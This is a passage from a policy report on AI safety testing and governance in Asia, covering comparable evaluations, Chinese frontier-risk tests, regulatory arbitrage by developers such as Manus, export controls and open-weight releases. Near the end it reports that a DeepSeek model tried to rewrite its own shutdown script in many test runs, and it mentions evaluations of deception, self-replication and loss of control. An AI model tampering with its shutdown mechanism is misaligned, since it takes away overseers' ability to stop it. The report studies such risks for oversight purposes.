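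| Faulty tasks | A wrong file name caused four of ten attempts at one task to fail | A trial run, and a rule for excluding broken tasks |
| Pass mark | The same model scored 67.5 percent on one hacking benchmark and 10.5 percent on another | A threshold tied to a specific set of tasks |

When Seah and colleagues analysed the hacking results together, the choice of benchmark had by far the largest effect. Raising the temperature, which makes output more random, hurt one model's performance but not the other's. Changing the prompt had no significant effect on success, and neither did removing a single tool, because the agents usually found a workaround. But with a tight token limit, an agent that needed 13 times as many tokens could run out before finding one, so a setting that makes no difference in one test may change the result of another.

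A protocol also has to identify the model exactly. A developer may offer several versions under one name, and a version with its safeguards removed may behave quite differently from the public one. Testers should record the version, the safeguards in place and any compression of the weights, and keep the logs for others to check.

If the protocol specifies every setting, though, testers may miss dangers that only a better prompt would reveal. A sensible compromise would be to run the test twice. In the first run, every institute would use identical settings so that officials could compare the scores. In the second, each institute would try to get the best performance it could from the model and report how much effort that took.

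The network's first joint guidance, published in July 2026, covers parts of such a protocol. It is for third-party evaluators, who test AI for governments and businesses (NAAIMES, 2026). It explains how to choose a test, keep settings and scoring comparable, draw out a model's abilities, and record and debug the results. The Australian AI Safety Institute's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) describes it as guidance for automated tests, in which software scores each answer without direct human judgement. The guidance is voluntary and sets no score at which a model counts as dangerous. The members plan to work next on agents, where the third exercise found the largest problems.

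### Chinese tests of frontier risks

Chinese institutions run their own evaluations, which outsiders can often read but seldom repeat. CAICT invites companies to register models for testing and then issues certificates, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026). In July 2025 it graded 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, mainly on whether they could be misused when writing code. It rated one model "controllable risk" (the safest category), three low-risk, nine medium-risk and two high-risk.

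CAICT has anonymised most of its other results. These can show that a problem exists. In one case, a Chinese reasoning model's rate of harmful output tripled when testers tried to manipulate it. But a regulator in Jakarta or Seoul cannot act on a result, let alone recognise it legally, without knowing which model it describes.

CAICT's early tests in 2026 examined agents that run on phones and other devices. AI Safety in China reports that the agents rarely produced harmful content but often failed to refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. The network's third exercise had found a similar weakness with different models and tasks. The tests CAICT announced for the first half of 2026 covered only some of the risks in its expanded benchmark.

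In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory published tests that come closer to those of Western institutes. They covered seven areas, including hacking, biological and chemical risks, deception and self-replication. The laboratory set a "yellow line" as an early warning and a "red line" for risks it considered intolerable. No model crossed a red line, but the laboratory could not rule out that most had crossed the yellow line in biology and chemistry. The tested models are now far behind the frontier, so the results are not evidence about today's models.

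Concordia AI, which publishes AI Safety in China, runs a platform that monitors Chinese and foreign models for risks from hacking, biological and chemical threats, and loss of control. For each area, testers measure how capable a model is and how well its safeguards work, then combine the two into a risk index. A capable model gets a higher index if its safeguards are weak. The index is sensible for comparing public services but less suitable for open-weight models, because users can remove their safeguards.

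The platform's results became more worrying during 2026. In May, Concordia AI found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. It released version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July, and in August it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold, according to its *AI Safety in China*. Some of that rise may come from changes to the tests. The threshold also differs from the Shanghai laboratory's red lines, so even two Chinese evaluators who have worked together on frontier risks do not produce interchangeable results.

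A Chinese standards group may try to bring such methods closer together. On 20 March 2026, TC260, the committee that writes the standards behind China's filing tests, announced an AI safety group called WG9. Its chair is Zhou Bowen, the head of the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The vice-chairs come from CAICT, the national cyber emergency team and two other state bodies that work on security. At the first meeting, on 31 March, Zhou called for exploring how countries could recognise each other's evaluation results.

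Zhou's position gives the proposal weight, but TC260 has not yet turned it into a project. The priorities TC260 published four days later include agent safety, guardrails, companion services and data protection, but do not mention recognition. Chinese support for the levels below recognition is clearer. In November 2026, the World Internet Conference called for coordinated safety evaluations that produce "comparable, interpretable and reviewable evidence".

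China could work towards comparable results without joining the network. For example, the Shanghai laboratory and Singapore's institute could test the same open-weight model on the same public tasks and publish their settings and scores. Neither side would need access to a secret test or an unreleased model, and the comparison would show how much their methods differ.

### The security objection

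Some tests are too dangerous to share freely. Questions that measure whether a model helps with biological weapons may themselves point an attacker towards useful steps, and others can copy a successful jailbreak. Developers could also train a model on leaked questions, deliberately or by accident, and it would then score well without being safer. Governments also have reason to keep hacking tests secret, because the tests may reveal which weaknesses their cyber agencies know about.

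This objection is a strong reason not to publish the test questions, but a weaker reason to withhold everything else. UK AISI reports that Canada's safety institute proposes "selective disclosure", in which evaluators explain a test's purpose and method but withhold dangerous datasets and details of jailbreaks. In ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian institute argues that reports should contain enough information for readers to understand, trust and responsibly use the results. The network still considered the right balance an open question in February 2026.

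Withholding the questions creates a problem for recognition, because officials would have to accept a score that their own testers cannot reproduce. Several arrangements could reduce the need for blind trust:

- The institutes could first test one model on harmless public tasks. If their scores disagreed there, nobody should rely on their secret tests.
- The institute that owns a secret test could run it on a model that the other country chooses, and report only the scores and the settings.
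- A few cleared experts from the other country could inspect the questions at a secure site without taking copies.

The second exercise is some evidence that allied governments can share tests, since France let the British institute run its internal hacking benchmark. But hacking is an easier case than biology, and France and the United Kingdom are close security partners. The United States and China are unlikely to share comparable tests soon. Agreement on public tasks also gives only limited assurance about secret ones, because a team that tests hacking well may test biology poorly.

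Refusing to share also has drawbacks. If every government builds its own biological test in secret, more people handle dangerous material, small institutes spend scarce money duplicating work, and nobody can tell why two results differ. It is probably best to share methods and scores widely, but to share the dangerous test questions themselves only among a few trusted institutes.

### What legal recognition would take

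Asian governments already recognise one another's tests for some digital products. Japan, South Korea, Singapore and India belong to the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, whose members accept certain security certificates for IT products. Singapore and South Korea have recognised each other's cybersecurity labels for consumer smart devices since January 2025. In both cases, the countries first agreed on a standard and on who could test against it. The products also stay much the same after certification.

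Frontier models lack most of these conditions. A developer can change a model's behaviour with an update, and people keep finding better ways to use an old one. A certificate would have to name one version, expire after a short time, and lapse if the developer substantially changed the model or its tools. For open-weight models, it should cover the weights on their own.

Recognition also needs a legal requirement that a foreign test could satisfy, and most Asian countries have none for dangerous capabilities. South Korea is the best place to start. Its science ministry could state in its notice on safety duties that developers may use evaluations by named foreign institutes in their risk assessment under Article 32. The ministry would not need a treaty to do this, and it could still ask further questions or order corrections.

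A Japanese ministry buying an AI service could accept a foreign test, but its officials would still have to check the service in Japanese. Singapore could include recognition of foreign tests in its planned scheme for accrediting testers. China's filing tests are poorly suited to cross-border recognition because they largely measure compliance with Chinese content rules, which foreign institutes have no reason to assess. Vietnam requires outside certification only for certain uses, so a foreign test of a general-purpose model could give the certifier evidence but could not replace the certificate.

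Governments would also find it easier to accept another country's test results than its judgement of whether the risk is acceptable. The Korean ministry could accept that a model solved 56 percent of an agreed set of hacking challenges in ten attempts, while deciding for itself whether that was too dangerous for South Korea. Singapore could set a different limit, and the developer would not have to repeat the test.

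## Do developers move, restructure or withhold models to avoid stricter rules?

AI companies move staff, offices and computing across Asian borders because of regulation, but in the two best-documented cases, American limits on investment and chips explain the move better than any Asian safety rule. Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, moved from China to Singapore before selling itself to the American company Meta, and Beijing then cancelled the sale. Alibaba and ByteDance train models in Southeast Asia, where they can use Nvidia chips that US export controls keep out of China. Neither move freed these companies from a safety duty, because most Asian AI rules depend on where a company offers its service.

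### Five forms of arbitrage

Regulatory arbitrage means choosing where or how to incorporate a company, or to develop or release a model, so as to face lighter rules. A developer has five main ways to do this, and most of them work or fail depending on the rule's territorial reach.

| Option | Asian rule it might avoid | Does the rule still apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Incorporate in another country | China's filing rules; South Korea's safety duties | Yes, if the company serves the public in mainland China or its AI affects users or markets in South Korea |
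| Train in another country's data centres | China's planned life-cycle standards | Unknown until China publishes them; the filing rules do not depend on where training takes place |
| Stay below a compute threshold | Article 32 of South Korea's AI Basic Act | No, wherever the developer is |
| Release through a foreign affiliate | China's filing rules; Vietnam's classification duty | Not in China, if the affiliate serves only customers abroad; yes in Vietnam, if it provides the system there |
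| Withhold the model from a market | All of that country's rules on AI services | No, but local users may reach the model anyway |

South Korea requires foreign AI companies to appoint a local representative only if they exceed certain revenue or user thresholds. If the ministry counts each company separately, a large developer could avoid this requirement by serving Korean customers through a new affiliate that stays below the thresholds. The affiliate would still owe any safety duties, but the ministry would have no local representative to contact and might have no practical way to punish violations.

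Staying below South Korea's compute threshold is a poor bargain. The hypothetical Californian model with 1 trillion active parameters would reach the threshold after

10^26 / (6 × 10^12) = 1.7 × 10^13 tokens,

or about 17 trillion. Its developer planned to use 30 trillion, so it would have to give up more than 40 percent of the training to avoid a duty whose breach costs at most about $20,000. It would be cheaper to shift some of the computing to work that the ministry's method may not count, such as generating training data with another model.

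A law's territorial reach cannot stop a developer from withholding a model either, because no government can force a developer to sell in its market. But a developer that withholds a model gives up all its revenue there.

### What would count as evidence

A developer's choice counts as arbitrage only if it results from a difference in rules and isn't explained equally well by chips, tax, capital or customers. A company that leaves soon after a government announces a rule is more likely to be avoiding it than one that left two years earlier. Launching a model in Japan but not in South Korea is stronger evidence of arbitrage if the developer expects similar sales in both. The move must also free the company from the rule, because moving gains it nothing if the rule still applies to it.

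A company's explanation for withholding a model is evidence of its motive, but not proof. In 2024 Meta withheld image-processing Llama models from the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation. It released the same models in other markets, which supports its explanation. But Meta was also lobbying for lighter European rules, so it had a reason to blame regulation.

Researchers also need to identify which rule the company was avoiding. If a company moves to avoid an investment restriction, that is regulatory arbitrage in a broad sense, but it is not evidence that stricter safety testing drives developers away.

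### Why Manus left China

Manus's parent company, Butterfly Effect, started in China. Chambers' *Offshore shell, onshore roots* traces the early development to a Beijing company founded in April 2022 and dates a related Singapore company to about 2023. Manus released its agent in March 2025. Within about two months, the Californian venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment, and by mid-2025 Manus had moved its headquarters to Singapore.

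Zhang (2026) writes that 40 of Manus's 120 employees, all core engineers, moved and the rest lost their jobs, but Chambers cites reports that most of the staff in China moved. Manus also closed its offices in Wuhan and Beijing and blocked visitors with Chinese internet addresses, according to the Internet Governance Project's *Identity engineering* (2026).

American capital best explains why Manus restructured. US rules restrict American investment in Chinese AI companies, and the Internet Governance Project argues that Manus restructured to comply with them after Benchmark invested. The timing fits this explanation, and Malay Mail (2025) reported in July that the US Treasury was reviewing the investment. Manus said it wanted to become an international company and use American models such as Claude.

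Access to chips is a weaker explanation for Manus's move to Singapore. *China's decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal* (Gordon, 2026) suggests that a Singaporean company could have obtained advanced Nvidia processors more easily. Manus denied that this was the reason, and its denial is plausible because the company builds its agents on other companies' language models rather than training its own.

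Manus may also have been escaping Chinese regulation. KrASIA's *Has China become too risky a home for AI startups?* cites several reports that the company's main aim was to reduce its exposure to geopolitical risk and tightening rules in China. Withers, a law firm, explains in *First public blocking of foreign acquisition on economic security ground* that Chinese companies often set up headquarters in Singapore to seem less Chinese to foreign investors and sometimes to face less scrutiny from Beijing, a practice known as "Singapore washing".

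China's AI safety rules are a weak explanation for Manus's move to Singapore. The filing rules would have covered Manus only if it served the Chinese public, whether the company ran the service from Beijing or Singapore. Manus avoided them by blocking Chinese users, which it could have done without moving anybody. The rules may still help explain why it gave up the Chinese market, since a public version there would probably have had to replace Claude with a Chinese model that officials had already accepted.

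### How Beijing reversed the sale

Manus announced on 29 December 2025 that it was joining Meta. Press estimates of the undisclosed price range from $2 billion to $2.5 billion. On 27 April 2026, the office of China's National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) that reviews foreign investment for security risks prohibited the acquisition and ordered the parties to undo it. *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026) describes this as probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign takeover in China's AI sector.

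On paper, an American company had bought a Singaporean one. Chambers reconstructs how Chinese law could nevertheless apply:

1. Engineers in China had done the early development, which gave the state a territorial connection.
2. China's Foreign Investment Law covers investment in China made "directly or indirectly", so it can reach a purchase that takes place abroad.
3. Officials reviewed the acquisition of the Manus "project", not of a Singapore company's shares. They could therefore treat the product, the technology and the team as continuous, even though the company had changed countries.
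4. Meta would have gained control of an important technology, which is a ground for a security review.

This account is partly inferred, because the published order gave no reasons. The Ministry of Commerce had also said in January that it would assess the deal under the rules on technology exports, data transfers and outbound investment, but the authorities have not publicly said that it broke any of them.

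*Global China, China-Shedding and Southeast Asia's Regulatory Challenge* (Kam, 2026), a commentary for a Singapore research school, identifies regulatory arbitrage as one of Beijing's four concerns, along with the origin of the technology, control over it and the loss of talent. Kam describes a commercial form of arbitrage, in which a sale can hide a company's Chinese connections while the product still depends on Chinese research, data and engineers. The argument does not depend on whether Manus's agents were safe, and the published order did not require anyone to test them.

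The order worked, although slowly. In August, Manus told users that it was separating from Meta and would delete some of their data. *外媒：收购Meta持股，腾讯将成Manus最大股东* (iFeng, 2026), citing Nikkei Asia, reports that Tencent and two venture capital firms, HSG and ZhenFund, agreed to buy Meta's shares for about what Meta had paid. By 8 October, Manus was independent again and had raised more than $500 million from investors led by Boyu Capital and IDG Capital, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026). Manus had also considered a joint venture incorporated in China, which could prepare it for a listing in Hong Kong.

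Beijing had unusual influence over the people involved. It reportedly barred the two founders from leaving China, and several of the main investors were Chinese. Zhang concludes that jurisdiction depends on connections like these rather than on where a company is registered. By the same logic, South Korea would struggle to stop a Californian developer with no staff, investors or property there, whatever the AI Basic Act provides.

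China has since made the route through Singapore harder. New outbound investment rules took effect on 1 July 2026, and the law firm Morrison Foerster, in *China's ODI Rules Just Changed*, sets out the main changes:

- The rules cover individuals living in China, such as founders, as well as companies.
- A company may need approval before it sends engineers abroad or trains foreign staff, if this would transfer restricted technology.
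- Officials can review a restructuring that takes place entirely abroad if it may affect national security.
- Violators face fines of 0.1 to 1 percent of the investment, and officials can order them to dispose of shares or ban them from investing abroad for up to three years.

Many details, including how the security review will work, depend on further rules. In October 2026, Chinese authorities were also considering export restrictions on leading models. Gordon expects some Chinese founders to respond by starting their companies abroad. Beijing would find that harder to reverse than Manus's move, because there might be no early development in China to base a review on.

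### Why Chinese developers train in Southeast Asia

Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models in Southeast Asian data centres by November 2025, according to a Financial Times report summarised in OODA Loop's *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips*. Two people with direct knowledge said such training had increased steadily since April, when the United States restricted sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for China. A data centre operator in Singapore said customers came for the best chips and that the arrangement was legal. The Chinese companies rent the computing power from non-Chinese operators in Singapore and Malaysia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba and ByteDance allegedly train Qwen and Doubao LLMs using Nvidia chips*.

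Some companies have gone to considerable trouble to avoid stricter rules. In March 2025, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of training data, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025). They rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips. Asia Times notes that the trip did not appear to violate any law.

ByteDance's plans are on a much larger scale. W.Media's *ByteDance deploys 36,000 Nvidea B200 chips worth US$ 2.5 billion in Malaysia* (2026) describes a project with Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian company. Aolani said in March 2026 that it was running about $100 million worth of hardware, so most of the cluster did not exist yet. If all 36,000 chips were in place and each sustained 10^15 operations per second, a little under half its rated speed, they could reach South Korea's compute threshold in

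10^26 / (36,000 × 10^15) = 2.8 × 10^6 seconds,

or about 32 days. A Chinese developer could therefore move from below the threshold to above it through a rental contract in Malaysia.

Graylin learned at the Shanghai AI conference that, as of July 2026, Chinese developers still trained frontier models largely on advanced Nvidia chips they accessed through partners abroad. Practitioners there described Huawei's chips as roughly two generations behind. A developer can train a model abroad and run it on Chinese chips at home.

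Access to chips explains these choices well. Offshore training increased after a new chip restriction, and developers went to places that had the chips. Malaysia has no binding general AI law, but Chinese companies did not need to go there to avoid China's AI rules. Those rules exempt development that does not serve the public in mainland China, wherever the training takes place, and a chatbot trained in Malaysia must go through the same filing as one trained in China before it opens to the Chinese public. Offshore training is therefore a way around American export policy and is not evidence that developers are avoiding Asian safety rules.

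Training abroad could still weaken future oversight. If China's planned life-cycle standards cover only training that takes place in China, developers will have a second reason to train elsewhere. If the standards apply to Chinese companies wherever they train, training abroad will not exempt them, but Chinese inspectors would have trouble visiting a Malaysian data centre.

Malaysia could also require data centres to report very large training runs, through the AI bill its government plans for 2027. Officials would then know about some frontier models before their release, which few Asian governments do now. Since July 2025 Malaysia has required a permit to move advanced American chips out of the country, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*, but this rule does not cover the models that customers train on them. Developers could respond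 to a reporting requirement by renting computing power in Thailand or Indonesia instead, which would be a much clearer case of safety arbitrage than anything in the current record.

### Withdrawals and delays in South Korea and Vietnam

South Korea and Vietnam have not yet given developers much reason to withhold a frontier model. South Korea has mostly deferred its small fines until at least 2027. Vietnam's law does not cover a general-purpose model until it becomes part of a product, and existing systems have until 2027 to comply. A company that stayed out of either country in 2026 could have done so for many other reasons, such as language, competition or a shortage of computing power.

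Complying with a law can delay a launch even when the developer isn't trying to avoid the law. A guide from the International Trade Administration advises American companies to deal with AI governance before they enter the Korean market. The preparations it lists include notices in Korean, labels for AI-generated content and records of how the company manages risk. A developer that followed this advice might launch in South Korea a few weeks later than in Japan, but it would still accept the Korean rules. The guide also calls South Korea an attractive market, partly because the government combines regulation with industrial support and a transition period.

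DeepSeek suspended new app downloads in South Korea after a privacy recommendation, almost a year before the AI Basic Act took effect, so the suspension is not evidence that developers withhold models to avoid stricter AI laws either.

A better test will be possible when the transition periods end in 2027. Researchers could record when each major model launches in Seoul, Hanoi, Tokyo and Singapore, and check whether Seoul and Hanoi begin to fall behind. They should also compare products that have new duties with products that don't. If a company delayed its medical AI in Vietnam but launched its general chatbot on time, the law would be a likely cause. If it delayed both, slow translation or weak demand might be equally good explanations.

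### One model or several versions?

A developer that stays in a strict market can change its model everywhere or only in that market. Christoph (2026), as summarised by Schwab and colleagues, expects most changes to stay local because AI compliance is divisible, meaning a developer can keep one model and vary the paperwork by country.

Iradukunda (2025) expects developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to follow it everywhere, because the Code's safety measures apply to the model itself and customising a model for each market is expensive.

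The disagreement is narrower than it first appears, because Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, whose developers may eventually have to change the model itself to reduce risk. Christoph argues that the EU could influence such changes only by specifying them early. The main question is therefore how much of a law concerns the model, and how expensive a second version would be.

The two arguments can be combined by comparing the costs of a developer's three options. It can apply the safeguard everywhere, which costs it L in markets that do not require the safeguard, for example because customers there find the model less useful. It can maintain a separate version for the strict market at a cost of V, or leave that market and lose a profit of P. The developer will choose the cheapest option, so the strict rule spreads to other markets only if L is smaller than both V and P.

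Suppose a developer earns a profit of $40 million a year in South Korea. The other figures are also invented, but they illustrate how the answer depends on the safeguard:

| Safeguard that South Korea requires | Cost elsewhere (L) | Cost of a separate version (V) | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A filter that blocks certain answers | $5 million | $0.1 million | Use the filter only in South Korea |
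| Removal of dangerous biology data before training | $5 million | $100 million | Sell the safer model everywhere |
| A large cut in the model's coding ability | $300 million | $100 million | Leave South Korea |

The third row matters for smaller markets, because a government whose market is worth little to the developer may lose access to the model instead of making it safer. If Japan, South Korea and Singapore all required the same safeguard, the developer would weigh its cost against the profit from all three countries, so leaving would be less attractive.

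A safeguard inside the model can be inexpensive to vary. Developers teach a model much of what to refuse late in training, in a stage that costs far less than the main training run. Some developers already offer government customers versions that refuse fewer requests. But each extra version needs its own tests, updates and security, so V is rarely as low as the cost of the additional training alone.

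China's content rules have already had effects abroad, which supports the view that rules can spread through the model itself. DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model in January 2025, and the model avoided many questions about Chinese politics even when foreigners ran it on their own computers. The next month, the American company Perplexity published a version it had retrained to answer them, which shows that others can cheaply reverse the effect once they have the weights.

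For now, Christoph's argument fits Asia better. Asian governments mainly require labels, notices, local contacts, content filters and documents, all of which a company can vary by country. South Korea's Article 32 goes further by requiring developers to reduce the risks of a qualifying model, but it lets them choose how. Iradukunda's argument would matter more if a large Asian market required a specific change to the model, such as removing dangerous data.

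Paperwork requirements can have wider benefits if complying with them takes real work, such as testing. A developer that has to test its model under South Korean law may find a fault and fix it for users everywhere. But Vietnamese law does not require the developer to share those test results, so it can withhold them, and Vietnamese officials would not learn about any fault it chose not to fix.

### Do governments compete by lowering safety rules?

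A regulatory race to the bottom happens when governments weaken their rules to attract companies from one another. Some concessions by Asian governments could fit this description. Vietnam's legislators dropped the planned duties for general-purpose models, South Korea postponed most fines, and India stopped demanding that companies get permission before releasing undertested models. Complaints from industry help explain the Indian and Korean decisions, and all three governments want to develop their AI industries. But governments can want this without trying to undercut their neighbours, and the total amount of AI law in Asia grew in 2025 and 2026.

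The evidence for competition through practical support is better. Graylin reports that Chinese local governments offer AI companies office space, faster logistics, some computing power and access to senior officials, which companies often value most. Beijing judges local leaders on jobs, growth in business and tax revenue, innovation and social stability, so they have a strong reason to attract companies.

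These local governments have little power to offer weaker safety rules. A provincial office could attract developers by reviewing their filings leniently, but the national internet regulator makes the final decision. Support can also come with conditions that companies dislike. Graylin found that central and local governments want shares in start-ups. Companies with plans abroad often resist because foreign customers and regulators distrust state ownership.

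Hong Kong is presenting itself as a place to try out AI under supervision and as a link between Chinese and Western standards. Vietnam is setting up a fund for AI development, and South Korea combines its new duties with industrial support. According to Kam, Singapore attracts companies with predictable law, the English language and good connections to both Chinese and Western investors. Singapore would keep these advantages if it made its safety tests mandatory, so it could probably do so with less risk of losing companies than a country that competes mainly on cost.

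Kam warns of an "AI race to the bottom" in Southeast Asia and wants ASEAN's working group on AI governance to agree on common expectations. The proposed checklist covers who controls a company, where its technology came from, how it obtains chips and where its data goes. This would help governments recognise a company that hides its Chinese connections or evades export controls, but ASEAN would need a separate agreement on safety tests to establish whether a model can help somebody build a weapon.

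Competition can also keep rules weak without any government relaxing them. A ministry that fears losing a data centre or research office may never propose a duty to test models, which would leave no repealed law or rejected bill as evidence. Vietnam's abandoned duties for general-purpose models are the closest visible example, although the change in the text does not show why legislators made it.

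## What do export controls and open-weight releases do to oversight?

A government can test a frontier model only if it has access to it. In 2026, the United States cut off all foreign nationals from two of its most advanced models for 18 days, and China proposed export controls on its largest models. But Chinese developers also kept publishing the weights of very capable models, which any safety institute in Asia, or any attacker, can keep permanently.

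How much testers can learn depends on the kind of access they have:

| Access | What testers can examine | Who can end the access |
|---|---|---|
| Public app or paid service | The model's behaviour with the developer's safeguards on | The developer or its government |
| Special access without safeguards | What the model can do when nothing blocks its answers | The developer or its government |
| Downloaded weights | The same abilities, the model's internal workings, and how easily retraining removes its safeguards | Nobody outside the testers' own country |

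### Eighteen days without Fable and Mythos

In June 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, released Fable 5 to the public. Gulf News' *AI firm pulls Fable, Mythos models after Trump export control directive* describes it as a limited version of Mythos 5, which Anthropic had restricted to a few users because of cybersecurity fears. That same week, on 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model.

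The order was an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that a particular item needs an export licence. The law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls export controls on AI models and access to them unprecedented. US law treats sharing controlled technology with a foreigner in the US as an export, so the order covered Anthropic's foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched off both models for all its customers, including Americans, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

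The department withdrew the order on 30 June. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the department's letter said a licence was "no longer required". Anthropic planned to restore Fable 5 worldwide the next day. The German broadcaster DW reports that OpenAI was also asked to offer GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners at first.

During those 18 days, a safety institute in Tokyo or Seoul could not have tested either model without the US government's permission. An agreement with the developer, like the one South Korea's institute has with OpenAI, could not have overridden the order. The Commerce Department authorised release to specific trusted partners, and such an exception could include foreign institutes, but only if the US government selected them.

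South Korea's government concluded that it needs its own frontier models. *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks* (Nam, 2026) reports that Ha Jung-woo, the minister-level vice chair of the presidential AI strategy council, warned in August that such export controls could return at any time. Ha argued that unequal access to leading models could create gaps in capability between countries. Ha also wanted to review the government's project to build national foundation models, because critics doubt that these models can compete with frontier models.

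The Japanese AI developer Sakana used the episode to advertise its Fugu Ultra model as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", according to Lawfare, an American publication on law and security. Lawfare's commentary argues that the order damaged trust among AI users around the world, even though the US government reversed it.

A domestic model would protect Korean or Japanese customers from another shutdown, but it would do little for oversight of American models. Testing a Korean model doesn't show what Mythos can do. Foreign attackers could still use an American model against Korean hospitals while Korean officials had no access to it.

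### China's draft export catalogue

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of banned and restricted exports. Twenty-three concern AI, and the rest concern biomedicine and solar power. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) presents the proposal as part of China's competition with the United States. The commerce ministry calls the proposal routine and says it targets no country.

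The AI entries in China's proposed export controls cover large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. They would ban the export of AI technology that generates and mutates malicious code. According to 华尔街见闻's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026), the ban would also cover large models trained on China's "core data", its most sensitive legal category, and high-performance agents built for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work. Technology that uses AI to find software vulnerabilities would be restricted, so exporters would need a licence.

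The draft identifies the most advanced large models through several tests. EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) lists these:

- training compute of 10^26 FLOP
- at least 2 trillion parameters
- a place in the global top ten in certain assessments of performance, use or efficiency.

The compute figure is the same as South Korea's, but the Korean law requires a model to meet two more conditions, while the Chinese tests are alternatives. This makes a large difference for models that use few of their parameters at a time. Suppose a model has 2 trillion parameters, of which 50 billion are active for each token, and learns from 30 trillion tokens:

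6 × (5 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 FLOP.

That is less than a tenth of the compute threshold, but the model would qualify if the ministries count all its parameters. The ranking test is less predictable, because the draft does not name the rankings and other companies' releases can move a model into or out of a top ten.

Whether a developer needs a licence depends on whether restricted technology moves out of China. The ministry explained the distinction in questions and answers that 凤凰网's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026) reproduces:

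| What a Chinese developer does with a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Sells access through an app, website or programming interface | No export control |
| Provides a lightweight version that runs on users' devices | No export control |
| Installs the model on a foreign customer's servers | Export control applies |
| Runs the model on its own cloud abroad | Export control applies, but an automatic licence may be available |
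| Publishes the weights | Automatic licence, almost immediately after reporting |
| Shares technology that is already public | No export control |

Researchers at major Chinese laboratories have asked whether the rules cover training or running models on rented, foreign-owned servers abroad, EconoTimes reports, citing Reuters. The answer matters to companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance, which train models in Southeast Asia.

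Public comments closed on 15 November. A temporary registration duty has applied since 16 October and will last until the final catalogue takes effect. A company must register before it transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses it for foreign use, or comes under a foreign owner or controller. It has to judge for itself whether its technology is on the list. A sale like that of Manus to Meta could therefore require registration if the company being sold owned listed technology in China.

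By 22 October, DeepSeek and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, had registered to release models openly and license them abroad, according to a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, cited in ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). Registration gives the state a checkpoint that the filing rules for chatbots lack, but it isn't a safety check. The ministry has not said that developers must test for dangerous capabilities to get the automatic licence.

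Beijing has good reasons to keep open-weight publication easy. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* points out that open models win goodwill, attract investors and talent, and bring customers to Chinese cloud companies. Open models also help developers that lack the chips to serve every user themselves. Concordia AI concluded in October that the controls would not end open-weight releases. But the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* reports signs that the government may later set different rules for different levels of risk.

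Under the draft, a foreign safety institute, such as a Korean one, could keep testing a restricted Chinese model through the model's public service. But the developer might need an ordinary export licence to install an unreleased model on the institute's own computers, even though publishing the same weights to the whole world would qualify for an automatic one. The ministry could avoid this by treating such tests as joint research, which also qualifies for automatic licences.

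### What regulators lose when a model can be downloaded

Suppose a developer in Shanghai files a chatbot with the authorities and then publishes its weights. Three weeks later, testers discover that the model can break into a type of software many Asian hospitals use.

Officials can no longer tell from filings which models people are using. A company in Jakarta can download a Chinese open-weight model, retrain it and publish the new version under another name, without sending anything back to China. Reviewing each version is impractical because Alibaba's Qwen models alone have more than 200,000 derivatives, according to the American law journal Just Security.

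**Recall** also fails. The developer can block the dangerous requests to its own chatbot within hours, but existing copies of the weights keep working.

**Monitoring** covers only the developer's own servers. The company may notice a chatbot user repeatedly asking about hospital software and close the account, but it can't see requests from an attacker who runs the model on a rented server.

**Incident reporting** then fails too. A deadline like South Korea's starts when the developer learns of an incident, and the Shanghai developer may never learn of this one. The hospital probably cannot tell which model the attacker used, and the attacker will not report the incident.

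A model can behave very differently without the safeguards on its developer's servers. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that in a November 2026 test by Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40 percent of runs without the provider's guardrails and in 12 percent with them. A regulator who tested only the online service would see the 12 percent rate, but the 40 percent rate is the better guide to how a downloaded copy would behave.

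### Controls that survive publication

Companies that host models on their servers are the most useful remaining control point for the largest models. A model with 2.7 trillion parameters takes up about 1.35 terabytes even when compressed to half a byte per parameter. Holding it in memory would take at least ten Nvidia H200 chips with 141 gigabytes each, so most people will use a hosted copy. Even developers can run short of computing power. Moonshot AI stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*.

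Governments could require hosts to keep filters on, respond to reports of misuse and remove versions known to be dangerous. In Semafor's *Chinese open weight models reignite AI safety debate*, the China technology expert Samm Sacks argues that safety depends on "who owns and operates" the server rather than on who made the model. This is largely right about the privacy of users' data but less convincing about hacking, because a criminal group can rent ten chips, perhaps in a country with no such rules, and smaller models need far less hardware.

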